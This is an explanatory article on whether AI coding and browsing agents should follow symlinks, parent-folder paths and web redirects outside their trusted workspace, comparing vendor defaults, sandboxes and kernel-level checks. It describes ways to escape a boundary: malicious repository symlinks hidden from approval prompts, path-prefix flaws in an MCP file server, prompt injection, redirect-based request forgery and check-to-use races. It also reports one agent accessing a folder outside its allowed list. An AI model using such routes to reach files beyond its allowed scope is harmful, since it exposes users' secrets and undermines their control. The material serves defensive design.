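# Whether AI agents should follow links and paths that lead outside their trusted environment

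## What it means for a path or link to lead outside

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file or fetching a web page, and other software carries them out. People usually give an agent a limited area to work in. A programmer starts a coding agent in one project folder, which becomes its workspace, and an online shopper may point a browsing agent at a single site. The trust boundary separates the files, sites and services the user gave the agent in this way from everything else it could reach.

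Files and web pages often refer to other locations. A configuration file may name a folder one level up. A folder may contain a symbolic link, a file system entry that points to another path, possibly in a distant part of the disk. A web page links to other pages, and the server behind a link can redirect the visitor to a different server. Any of these references can begin inside the trust boundary and end outside it, sometimes with no sign of this in the reference's text. Designers of agents disagree about what an agent should do then. It can follow the reference with whatever access its user has, refuse to follow it, or stop and ask. For web addresses, it can also decide based on where the address came from.

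### From a tool call to an open file

The model produces only text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions such as opening a file. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The harness first assembles a list of messages from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and passes the list to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call (the name of a tool plus arguments such as a file path), the harness parses the call, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and passes the longer list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

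When a user asks for a summary of `notes.txt`, the model outputs a call to a read tool with that filename as its argument. The harness has the operating system open the file, then adds the contents to the text the model reads. Web requests work similarly. The model supplies an address, and software on the user's machine or on a server that hosts the agent contacts it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways that coding agents access files. They can use built-in tools, which the harness implements for common operations such as reading, editing and searching, or a shell tool that runs arbitrary commands. When an agent uses a built-in tool, the harness receives the exact path and can allow the access, refuse it or ask the user. For a shell command, the harness receives only the command's text, and the programs that the command starts open files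 on their own.

On either route, the access happens with the user's permissions. Operating systems grant file access by user account, so if a programmer named Ana starts a harness, it runs under her account and can open any file she can. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compare this to ring 0, the most privileged mode of a processor, because the model's output carries the user's full authority no matter whose text led to it. The comparison exaggerates a little, since an ordinary account cannot do everything on a machine, but Ana's account can do anything to her own documents. The documentation for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, warns that the shell tool has the user's authority over files, processes and the network. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* describes a similar exposure, in which an agent without isolation can send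 network requests from the user's workstation, where passwords, source code and personal files are within reach.

The operating system therefore handles this as one account opening a file, whether or not the file is in the workspace. The workspace boundary exists only where a program checks for it, either in the harness or in a sandbox. Anthropic, the maker of the coding agent Claude Code, stresses that the harness enforces permission rules and the model does not, so instructions in a prompt influence what the model attempts but do not change its permissions. A sandbox is a restriction outside the model on what a process can read, write or contact. Sandboxes differ in what they cover. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the sandbox covers both the agent's built-in file operations and the commands it starts, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. In the editor VS Code, the built-in file tools are outside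 the process sandbox and go through separate permission checks, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*.

### Where a written path ends up

A boundary check must determine which file a path reaches, and this is not always clear from the path as written. The operating system reads a path from left to right, one component at a time, in a process called path resolution. A relative path starts from the current folder. The component `..` moves up to the parent folder. If a component is a symbolic link, the system substitutes the path stored in the link and continues from there. The file it finally reaches is called the resolved target.

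Suppose Ana's home folder is `/home/ana` and the workspace is `/home/ana/shop`. The workspace holds an ordinary file, `notes.txt`, and a symbolic link, `latest.txt`, that points to a diary in the home folder. A third path in the table comes from a script in the project.

| Written path | What the operating system does | Resolved target | Inside the workspace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | Finds an ordinary file | `/home/ana/shop/notes.txt` | Yes |
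| `../taxes.txt` | Moves up to `/home/ana`, then finds the file | `/home/ana/taxes.txt` | No |
| `latest.txt` | Finds a link and continues from the path stored in it | `/home/ana/diary.txt` | No |

A careful reader can spot the second case from the two dots, but not the third, because `latest.txt` looks just like an ordinary file such as `notes.txt`. Slides on agent permissions from UT Austin give the example of a path named `exports/latest` inside a code repository that resolves to a payroll file elsewhere on the machine. A check that looks only at the text of a path can miss both the dots and the link. The slides recommend resolving the path and then testing whether the result is under the permitted folder.

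A link followed by `..` can also mislead programs that simplify paths as text. Suppose Ana's workspace contains a link named `photos` that points to the folder `/home/ana/media/photos`, and a program is given the path `photos/../notes.txt`. If the program works only on the text, it cancels `photos` against `..` and gets `notes.txt` in the workspace. Linux and macOS follow the link before moving up, so they reach `/home/ana/media/notes.txt`, outside the workspace. A boundary check has to resolve paths in the same order as the system that will open the file.

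The path that defines the boundary may also need resolving. On macOS, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`. According to Anthropic, until version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, a rule that denied access to a linked folder did not apply when a path gave the folder's real location, so a rule against `/etc` did not block `/private/etc`. Now a rule that allows access applies only if both the requested path and the resolved target match it, and a rule that denies access applies if either does. Permission to read Ana's workspace would therefore not extend to `latest.txt`. If Claude Code cannot work out where a path leads, for instance because two links point at each other, its file tools refuse the operation. They also check the location again when opening an approved file, since a link can change between the check and the use.

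### Where a web link ends up

A web link can lead to a different host from the one in its address, because the server can redirect the request. Suppose Ana's agent is reading a manual at `docs.example.org` and follows a link to `https://docs.example.org/manual`. The server replies with a redirect, a short response that gives another address, `https://files.example.net/manual.html`, instead of a page. Most software then requests that address automatically, so the page comes from `files.example.net`.

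Before each request, the software must also look up the host name's numerical network address in the domain name system (DNS). Whoever controls the name chooses that address and can pick one that belongs to a machine on a private network.

Rules that match the text of an address have the same problem as rules that match the text of a path. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to limit a download command to GitHub. A short link on another host can redirect to GitHub without matching the rule. The reverse matters more for safety, since a link on a permitted host can redirect to a different host. Designers also choose how much a permission covers. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, approval for `https://example.com` does not cover the unencrypted `http` version or a subdomain.

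### The compiler that overwrote the bills

This kind of problem is older than language models, and its usual name comes from a short paper about a compiler. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's programmers had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to the file (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

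The directory also held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing information. A user learned the file's name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler then requested that the operating system open the file for writing. The system allowed this because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects each. The compiler could have refused file names in other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused anything in SYSX, but the programmers wrote its code before that name existed, and a user with proper access might want output in that directory. Banning only (SYSX)BILL would have left other sensitive files there exposed, and the ban would have needed an update for every new one. Meanwhile, the system's general rules for when a program could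 open a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the person who ran it and the license, and no way to specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. This helped, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to have programs hold capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, much as one program today can pass another an open file. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. The term "confused deputy" now means a program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority.

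### Why agents fit the pattern

Security researchers call a program's authority "ambient" when it applies to everything the program does, no matter who prompted the action. The compiler's license gave it ambient authority within SYSX. A coding agent running under a person's user account has ambient authority over most of that person's files.

The closest match to Hardy's story doesn't require anyone to trick the model. Suppose Ana downloads a project from a stranger and asks the agent to summarise every file in it, and one entry is a symbolic link to a file in Ana's home folder. The stranger chose the path, and Ana's account gives the agent permission to open it. The agent does what Ana asked, just as the compiler did what its programmers had written.

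Prompt injection makes the comparison with Tymshare looser and the problem bigger. The term refers to text in a file or web page that a model treats as an instruction although the user did not write it. Microsoft gives the example of a retrieved document that tells the agent to drop the user's request and follow another workflow. Tymshare's user controlled only the name of the output file, whereas injected text can influence which tool the model calls, on what path, and what it does with the result. This is possible because, according to Li and colleagues, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach one model in the message list, and the model cannot tell them apart. This is a strong claim, and they add that some defenses against prompt injection try to supply the missing separation. Pirch and colleagues found trusted and untrusted text in one shared context in all four of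 the general-purpose agents they examined.

The compiler analogy is also no longer useful here, because Tymshare's first repair has no counterpart for agents. The compiler's programmers knew which write was for the user and which was for the statistics, so they could select the right authority for each. The harness can't do this for tool calls because it has no reliable record of whose words produced them.

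Quarkslab, a security firm, puts the fix inside the tool. In its example, a medical assistant's lookup tool accepted any patient number, and the fix is to compare that number with the identity of the logged-in user. This works because each record belongs to one patient. But nearly every file on Ana's laptop belongs to Ana, so an ownership check would allow access to her diary and tax return as well as the project. The harness needs to check against some other boundary, and the workspace is the usual choice.

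Server-side request forgery is the network version of the confused deputy. An outsider supplies an address, and a server fetches it from inside a network, where it can reach machines that the outsider cannot. The server's position gives it ambient authority, because internal services often accept any request that comes from inside. The term comes from web servers and fits an agent on a laptop only loosely, but the agent is in the same position whenever it fetches an address it found on a page. Even if that address passes a check, it can redirect the agent to an internal one.

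Codex has an optional network filter that addresses part of this problem. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the filter blocks host names that resolve to local or private addresses, even if the user has put them on the allowlist of permitted destinations. OpenAI says this check reduces but does not eliminate the risk from names that resolve to one address when the filter checks them and another when the connection opens.

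### Four kinds of crossing

What an agent does outside its trusted environment matters as much as whether it leaves. It can read or write a file there, fetch a remote page, or send data out, and a sensible rule for one of these actions may be a poor rule for another.

Reading is the one action of the four that cannot be undone, though it looks the mildest because it leaves the disk unchanged. As Zhong and colleagues point out, an agent cannot unread a secret. In most products, the agent also sends what it reads to the model. Requests to the model include code snippets and tool results, as Microsoft notes, and a provider may host the model elsewhere even when the agent edits files locally. A stray read of Ana's diary may therefore expose it to the model's provider, though not yet to a stranger.

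A write can destroy something, and backups help with that. The less obvious danger is that it can cause harm later. NVIDIA singles out files such as `~/.zshrc`, a start-up file in the home folder that the shell executes automatically. A change there takes effect in a later session, which may have nothing to do with the agent and runs outside whatever sandbox contained the original task.

Fetching a page brings in text written by strangers, which may contain a prompt injection. To limit this risk, Codex by default answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of from live pages, though OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. Permission to contact a site is separate from trust in what it returns. An older VS Code harness, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, can ask the user to approve each separately, once before sending the request and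 once before passing the returned text to the model.

An agent that sends data out can leak it by mistake. Moving private data to someone not entitled to it is usually called exfiltration. NVIDIA names source code and `~/.ssh`, the folder that holds a user's login keys, as major targets. It recommends blocking network connections from sandboxed commands unless a person approves them, and using narrow allowlists to reduce the number of approval prompts.

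The categories overlap in practice. Every fetch sends a request, and the address in that request can carry data to whoever runs the server. Reading a file can also trigger a network request. On Windows, a path may name a shared folder on another computer, and Anthropic warns that looking up such a path can contact that computer and send it the user's credentials. Claude Code checks these paths separately.

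Products that separate the four tend to allow broad read access. When a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, shell commands can by default read the whole computer except certain folders but write only in the working folder, and Anthropic controls network access separately through a proxy. Such broad read access is tolerable so long as commands can't send data out, so the arrangement depends heavily on the network control.

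### What six coding tools do by default

Zhong and colleagues recorded how the built-in tools of six coding harnesses treated paths outside the project by default. Cursor, an AI code editor, allowed access, while Claude Code and OpenCode required the user's approval. Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, required approval for reads and denied writes. Google's Gemini CLI and Copilot in VS Code denied both. These policies apply only to built-in tools, and shell commands in the same product can behave differently. Claude Code, for example, runs a fixed set of read-only commands, such as `cat` and `grep`, without a prompt unless the user restricts reads outside the working folders.

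Some of the defaults have since changed. OpenCode's documentation used to list "ask" as the default for outside folders, but according to OpenCode's *Permissions*, the agent now reads and edits outside the project without a prompt unless the user adds a rule. Zhong and colleagues found that Codex refused to edit files outside the workspace, but OpenAI says it now asks first. Anthropic has added an optional setting that makes Claude Code's file tools refuse to read outside the working folders in every mode. Gemini CLI seems unchanged, as its file tools are still confined to a root directory according to Google's *File system tools reference*.

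According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, the agent can read files and search code without approval. Cursor also has a setting called External-File Protection. In mid-2026, a user reported on the company's forum, in the thread *Cursor violates External-File Protection*, that the agent had read a parent folder with the setting on. The reply was that this was not a bug, because the setting limits only writing, and that no setting yet blocked all reads above the workspace. According to a reply in another thread, *Serious Boundary Issue bypass*, the protection covers the edit tool, while terminal commands follow the separate run mode and sandbox settings.

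VS Code is harder to compare. Microsoft is moving users to a new Copilot harness in which approval to read a file does not imply approval to edit it, and its approval documentation gives no default for paths outside the workspace.

| Tool | Outside paths by default, as recorded by Zhong and colleagues | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Allowed | Reads need no approval; a setting can limit outside writes by the edit tool |
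| Claude Code | Asked | Optional setting refuses outside reads in every mode |
| OpenCode | Asked | Allowed unless the user adds a rule |
| Codex CLI | Asked for reads, denied writes | Asks before outside edits |
| Gemini CLI | Denied | File tools work only within a root directory |
| VS Code Copilot | Denied | New harness with separate read and edit approvals; no default given for outside paths |

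## The case for following with the user's authority

Cursor lets its agent read files outside the project without asking, and there is a reasonable case for that default. On this view, an agent is one more program running under Ana's account, so when it works for her, it should have the same access she does. A link that leaves the workspace is part of how she has arranged her files.

### What other programs do with a link

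Operating systems already work this way. According to the Linux man-pages project's manual page on symbolic links, *symlink(7)*, nearly every system call (a program's request to the operating system) follows links in the folder part of a path, and most also follow a link at the end of it. Commands also follow a link that the user names, so printing a link prints the file it points to, but deleting or renaming a link affects only the link. On older systems, each command handled links differently, which confused people, and *symlink(7)* asks other applications to follow the common rules.

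Following a link also gives nobody new access. Linux ignores the permissions of an ordinary link and checks whether the user may open the file it points to. If a link in Ana's project points to a colleague's private folder, she gets an error. A harness that doesn't follow links therefore blocks only files that the operating system would let her open.

However, commands that work through a whole folder tree, such as a recursive copy, do not follow the links to other folders they find inside it unless the user requests it. An agent told to summarise every file in a project is doing something similar, so Unix practice gives clearer support for following a link that Ana names than for following every link the agent finds.

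### Ordinary work that leaves the project

Code libraries are the most common reason to leave a project folder. pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, can keep one copy of each library in a store that all the projects on a machine share. As pnpm's *Global Virtual Store* explains, each project's dependency folder then holds only symbolic links into the store, so an agent checking how a library function behaves has to leave the project to read the function's code. pnpm recommends this set-up to people who run several coding agents on separate copies of a repository, because each extra copy takes almost no disk space. Bun, a competing tool, has a similar store that, according to Bun, makes repeat installs roughly seven times faster.

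Neither tool does this for projects by default yet, although pnpm plans to. For now, pnpm fills a project with hard links, which are extra names for the same file, so a path check finds nothing outside the workspace. Bun's *Global virtual store* warns that tools which scan the dependency folder without following links may behave differently.

The shared store is a better argument for letting agents read through links than for letting them write through links. pnpm describes the store as shared writable state, suitable only for projects and users that trust each other. An agent that patches a library through one project's link changes it for every project that uses the same copy.

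Build tools can also need files outside the workspace. Rust's standard tools, cargo and rustup, keep their files in the home folder. Google's Antigravity editor has a strict mode that confines the agent to the workspace, and svenknobloch reported in *Allowlist for non-workspace file access in strict mode* that these tools failed there. The agent could edit Rust code but could not build or test it.

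Repositories also depend on folders beside them. Git, the version-control system, lets a programmer check out several branches at once, each in its own folder, called a worktree. Each worktree contains a file with the path of the main repository, which is usually elsewhere on the disk. In March 2026, Matej reported in *Sandboxing blocks access to the .git file of a git worktree* that Cursor's sandbox blocked even reading this file, so every Git command failed. According to Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes*, an agent in a Docker sandbox that is given only the worktree folder can edit files but cannot commit, switch branches or check what has changed. Docker's alternative is a full clone of the repository inside the sandbox, which lets the agent use Git without opening up the rest of the disk. Users who are willing to change how their folders are laid out can therefore avoid some crossings.

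People often keep configuration in their home folder because they want the same settings everywhere. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they can keep one set of rules there and link it into several projects, and the agent loads linked rules normally. For personal instructions that should apply in every worktree, Anthropic suggests importing a file from the home folder with a line in the project's instruction file. The first time a project does this, Claude Code lists the outside files and asks for approval. pnpm's developers link a shared folder of Claude Code settings, including the list of approved commands, into each worktree of their own repository. Gemini CLI user davdelven made a similar request in *Support Cross-Folder File Referencing in Gemini CLI Sessions*, asking Google to let several subprojects use one central context file without copying it into each.

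Research on the web moves between sites even more freely. Hamano's announcement of a 2024 Git release, *Git v2.45.2 and friends to unbreak "git lfs" and others*, directs readers to one site for the source archives and to others, including GitHub, for copies of the repository. The debate behind the release is in a separate mailing-list archive. An agent confined to the announcement page could report what changed but would miss most of the debate. Ana would click through without hesitating. Because these pages are public, an agent that does the same uses very little of her authority, though it uses much more when it browses with her logged-in accounts.

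### When tools stop following links

Several products have accidentally shown the harm that refusing to follow links can do. In December 2025 an update to Cursor stopped the editor from reading linked rule files. "Our whole org woke up to broken AI," a user wrote in *Cursor no longer can follow symlinks to rules .mdc files*. The user's company kept its instructions for AI tools in one folder and linked them into the places where Cursor and Claude Code look for them. After the update the agent worked without any of these instructions, and the user got no warning because Cursor's interface at first still showed the rules as active. Version 2.5 fixed the problem. The links led to another folder in the same repository, so a rule that refused only outside targets would have allowed them. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against refusing all links than against refusing only those that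 lead outside.

Following links for some operations but not others can be worse than always following them or always refusing. *Cursor doesn't follow symlinks*, a Windows user's 2026 report, describes an agent that could create files in a linked folder but could not find them in a later chat. The agent concluded that the files did not exist and overwrote them with new ones. Cursor's staff confirmed that the agent could write through the link but not read back, and suggested opening the linked folder directly as the workspace as a workaround.

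Milder failures are easy to overlook. In *Codebase Index Does Not Include Files Within Symlinked Directory*, a user reported that Cursor's search index skipped a documentation folder on another drive, and thought this made the agent slower and its answers worse. *Sandboxed `pnpm install` creates noisy `.pnpm-store/` inside project* (August 2026) describes an install in Cursor's sandbox that created a new package store inside the project instead of using the shared one. The install worked, but it left extra files for the user to keep out of version control.

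Git's developers had a similar experience without any AI. In 2024 they fixed a flaw in which Git, while copying a repository, followed a link it had just written and wrote into its own private folder. As a second layer of protection, they added a check that reported any stored link pointing into that folder. git-annex, a tool for managing large files, keeps its data in that folder and links to it from the project, so the check stopped its users from pushing their repositories to some hosts, including GitLab. Git's maintainer, Hamano (2024), wrote in *Fix various overly aggressive protections in 2.45.1 and friends* that he was ambivalent about removing the check, partly because users could turn the warnings off. He removed it anyway, and in his announcement he promised more precise replacements if they proved necessary. Even developers with expert knowledge of Git had not foreseen which legitimate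 links the check would catch.

### Why users switch protection off

Supporters of following also argue that strict rules are self-defeating, because people turn them off when they can't get their work done. Most coding agents make this easy. Claude Code has a bypass mode that removes permission prompts, Cursor has a setting called Run Everything, and Codex has a "full access" option in its permissions menu.

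Many people use these modes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. About 62% of users have tried that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

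The usual reason for letting an agent follow links with the user's authority is that permission prompts interrupt work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that developers cannot start a large task and walk away with the default prompts. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted a different mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and moving towards bypassing the checks altogether. A sandbox avoids the prompts, though Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

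These figures support the argument only in part. Anthropic published them to promote a replacement for manual prompts, and the prompts cover many kinds of commands, most of which may have nothing to do with outside paths. Individual complaints are better evidence about the workspace boundary. In the thread *"Agent Non-Workspace File Access" needed for the agent to work with project files*, an Antigravity user reported that after an update the agent no longer recognised the open project as its workspace. The only remedy the user found was to grant access to everything on the computer, which the user called a massive security risk. Cursor's staff told Matej that the only workaround for the worktree problem was to do without the sandbox, and another user promptly asked how to disable it.

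These users, however, wanted less than full access. svenknobloch wanted to keep strict mode on and add a few permitted folders. Matej expected that listing the main repository as an extra permitted path would make Git work. Some products already allow this. OpenAI lets Codex users name additional writable folders and presents this as a way to work across directories without removing the sandbox entirely. Anthropic has a similar setting. The complaints are good evidence against a boundary that users cannot adjust, but weaker evidence for having no boundary, except for people who will never maintain a list.

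Anthropic has since moved some way towards letting agents follow outside paths, at least for reads. In August 2026, auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. In this mode, according to Anthropic, the agent's file tools read paths outside the working folder without asking, though they still ask in manual mode.

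### Trust in the directory

The arguments so far concern convenience, but Anthropic has also made one about responsibility. In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported that a malicious repository could contain a link that looked like a settings file but led to a sensitive file elsewhere, and that Claude Code's request for approval named only the link. Anthropic closed the report the next day. In a reply reproduced in Wiz's *GhostApproval*, it said the scenario "falls outside our current threat model" because the user had confirmed trust in the directory before the session began and had then approved the edit.

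A threat model sets out which attackers and harms a system should defend against and what the system's designers assume. A lock maker plans for burglars without keys, and doesn't count it as a fault if the owner lets one in. In this case, Anthropic assumed that the user had judged the folder safe.

Claude Code asks for that judgement the first time someone runs it in a codebase. According to Anthropic, a project's hooks, which are shell commands that run automatically at set points in a session, can run only after the user accepts. This makes the argument stronger than it was in Anthropic's reply to Wiz. Whoever controls a trusted folder can already get commands run under the user's account, and those commands can reach the same files as any link, so refusing to follow the link would not protect those files. Anyone who downloads a stranger's project and runs its install script gives the stranger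 the same access, with or without an agent.

The main objection is that a user can trust a folder without knowing where its links lead. Wiz argues that consent requires accurate information, so a person who sees the name of a settings file has not agreed to change a login file in the home folder. By this reasoning, the second approval adds nothing to the first, because the prompt left out the link's destination, the one fact that might have changed the answer. AWS, Google and Cursor treated similar behaviour in their own products as a flaw and fixed it.

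Defenders can reply that no tool can guarantee the safety of a repository its user chose to trust. A project may hold thousands of files, any of which could do harm when it runs, and if a harness checked the links, users might assume it had checked everything else. Anthropic's documentation makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them.

The reply is convincing about code but much less so about links. Nobody can say in general whether a program is malicious, but the harness can instantly work out a link's target and show it without judging the repository. A company can therefore hold the user responsible and still show where a link goes, as Anthropic seems to accept in practice. In July 2026 it told Wiz that the edit prompt had included a warning about links since version 2.1.32, released nine days before the report. That does not quite fit Wiz's account,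 which lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* likewise reported that Anthropic does not consider the finding a vulnerability but had already added mitigations.

The two consents are also less dependable than in the case Anthropic described. Anthropic notes that Claude Code skips the trust check when it runs non-interactively, as in automated scripts. Claude Code also saves the user's answer for each directory, so trust given earlier would presumably cover a link added in a later update. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions instead of the user, so many users give only the first consent.

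## The case for refusing whatever resolves outside

Supporters of refusal want code outside the model to work out where each path or address leads and refuse any target beyond the trust boundary, regardless of the model's output or instructions in a file or web page. This does not rely on the user's consent during a session. If the user wants the agent to use another folder, they add it to the boundary themselves. Gemini CLI's file tools work roughly this way, as does Claude Code's optional setting that blocks outside reads.

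Telling the model to stay in the workspace is a poor substitute for refusing paths that lead outside it. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and in 56 of them the model had not followed an explicit instruction. In 28 reports, the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's context when it shortened a long session to save space, so a better model alone would not have solved that problem.

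Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system and the harness to the kernel, the core of the system. The user may request any file, but the kernel decides whether to allow access. The four agents they examined instead checked file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so an attacker who takes over the input-handling code can also get past the check.

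There is also evidence that agents do harm outside their projects. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose extent they could establish affected system files, personal files or secrets outside the project. People tend to report dramatic losses, so this figure does not show how often agents act outside their projects. More than half of the cases were inside the project, where refusing paths that lead outside gives no protection.

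### Comparing the text of two paths

The simplest check compares the requested path with the path of the permitted folder. Anthropic's filesystem server relied on such a check in 2025. The server lets AI applications read and write files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Whoever sets up the server lists the folders it may use. Before each operation, the server tested whether the requested path began, character for character, with the path of a permitted folder.

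A neighbouring folder can pass this test. If the permitted folder is `/home/ana/shop`, then `/home/ana/shop-accounts` begins with the same characters but is a separate folder beside it. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found the flaw in March 2025, according to Beber's *EscapeRoute*. It is listed as CVE-2025-53110 in the public catalogue of software flaws, and Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity 7.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-53110* (2025). The fix is to compare whole folder names, so that a path counts as inside only if it equals the permitted path or continues it with a slash.

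Even a correct text comparison would approve `latest.txt`, the link in Ana's workspace that leads to her diary. The server's developers had foreseen this and added a second step, which followed any link to its real target and raised an error if the target was outside. The step failed because they had written the error-handling code for new files, which do not exist yet and so cannot be resolved. Checking the parent folder instead makes sense for a new file, but the server did the same when a link's target was forbidden. It checked the folder that held the link, which was allowed, and went ahead with the original path.

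This second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, has the same severity score in OSV, a database of open-source flaws (*CVE-2025-53109*, 2025). Together the two flaws allowed reading and writing anywhere the server's account could reach. Anthropic released a fix for both on 1 July 2025, three months after Beber reported them.

During one of Beber's tests, Claude rechecked its list of permitted folders, noticed that it had used one that wasn't on the list, and suggested that this might be a security vulnerability. Claude was right, and the fault was in the code, but it had already accessed the folder.

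### Resolving first, and the race that remains

A reliable check resolves the whole path, including any links, before comparing the result with the permitted folder. It uses the parent-folder rule only when the file is actually missing, and refuses the path on any other error.

A gap remains between the check and the use. Suppose the harness resolves `notes.txt`, finds an ordinary file in the workspace and approves it. Before the harness opens the file, a build script that the agent started earlier replaces `notes.txt` with a link to the diary, so the harness opens the diary instead. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

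The filesystem server now has a partial defence. Glama's *Write File*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, reproduces the code. To create a file, the server opens it in a mode that fails if anything, including a link, already has that name. To replace an existing file, it writes the new contents to a randomly named temporary file, then renames that file over the old one. If a link has the old file's name at that moment, the rename replaces the link instead of following it.

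This protects only the last part of the path. A folder earlier in the path could still be replaced by a link between the check and the write, and renaming doesn't protect reads. Claude Code's second check at the moment of opening covers reads too, but it still depends on the harness doing the comparison correctly.

### Letting the kernel check while it opens

Linux can close the gap by making the check part of opening the file. The system call openat2, available since Linux 5.6, takes a folder that the program has already opened, a path to look up from there, and flags that restrict how the kernel may resolve the path. According to the Linux manual's *openat2(2)*, the flags are mainly for trusted programs that have to open untrusted paths, which is what a harness does.

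With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, every step of the path must stay inside the starting folder. The kernel permits `..` if it doesn't climb out, but rejects absolute paths and links that store them, even if they would lead back inside. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` makes the starting folder act as the top of the file system for that one operation, so absolute links start from that folder and `..` at the top stays there. `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` rejects any symbolic link in the path, wherever it leads.

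The table shows what each flag does when used alone from Ana's workspace, `/home/ana/shop`. Here `latest.txt` stores the absolute path `/home/ana/diary.txt`, and `current.txt` links to `notes.txt` in the same directory.

| Path | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `../taxes.txt` | Refuses | Looks for `taxes.txt` in the workspace | Opens Ana's tax file |
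| `latest.txt` | Refuses | Looks for `home/ana/diary.txt` in the workspace | Refuses |
| `current.txt` | Opens `notes.txt` | Opens `notes.txt` | Refuses |

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` most closely matches the policy of refusing whatever resolves outside. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` confines the agent just as well, but the agent may get a "file not found" error, or even a different file, with no sign that the link was meant to lead elsewhere. That behaviour suits a program working on a complete copy of another system's files, where absolute links should stay within the copy.

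`RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` is too strict because it would break the linked rule files that Cursor's users depended on, and too lax because it still lets a path leave the directory through `..`. The manual advises developers to make the flag configurable unless they need it for a specific security purpose, because links are so widely used.

The kernel also has to handle races, in which another process moves folders during the lookup. If the kernel cannot confirm that a `..` stayed inside, openat2 returns an error and the program may try again. Getting this right is hard even for kernel developers. FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, had an earlier flag for the same purpose, but according to the manual, a bug left the flag effectively insecure. FreeBSD 13 replaced it with one modelled on the Linux version.

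The openat2 system call exists only on Linux, and glibc, the usual C library there, has no ready-made function for it, so developers have to invoke it directly. It also protects only the files that the harness opens itself, not those that shell commands open.

### Sandboxes around whole processes

A process sandbox covers shell commands too. Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel, lets an ordinary program restrict itself without administrator rights. Before running a command, a harness can start a process that lists the folders it may read or write and then gives up access to the rest. Salaün (2026) writes in *Landlock* that every process started from that one inherits the restrictions and can add to them but not remove them. The kernel follows any links and applies the rules to the location it reaches as part of the access itself, so swapping a link at the last moment doesn't bypass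 them.

Bubblewrap, another Linux tool, gives a command its own view of the file system, containing only the folders the harness mounts. If Ana's home folder is not among them, her diary has no path in that view and `latest.txt` leads nowhere. On macOS, the usual choice is Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, in which the kernel checks operations against a profile of rules.

Zhong and colleagues compared six coding tools. For sandboxing, Codex CLI and Cursor used Landlock, Claude Code and VS Code Copilot used Bubblewrap, and Gemini CLI used Docker containers. OpenCode had no sandbox. Only Codex CLI and Cursor turned their sandboxes on by default, and both could offer to rerun a failed command without the sandbox.

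Older kernels support only some of Landlock's restrictions. Salaün recommends applying whatever the kernel supports, and the sample code continues without Landlock if the kernel lacks it. That is sensible when Landlock is extra protection against a program's own bugs, but it is a bad fit for a policy of refusal because Ana might think a boundary is in place when it isn't.

Sandlock, a Linux sandbox for commands run by AI agents, takes the stricter approach and will not start on kernels older than Linux 6.12. Its design depends on when the information needed for each decision becomes available (Wang and Zheng, 2026, *Sandlock*). The folders a command may use, the ports it may connect to and the system calls it may never make are all known in advance, so Sandlock gives these rules to the kernel before the command starts. It uses two kernel features, Landlock for folders and ports and seccomp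 for system calls.

Other questions, such as which address a connection will go to, can't be answered until the command is running. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the destination from the command's memory, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection on a duplicate of the command's network socket. The kernel never rereads the address from the command's memory, so another part of the command can't swap in a different one after the check. If Sandlock can't answer a question without a race, it refuses the operation.

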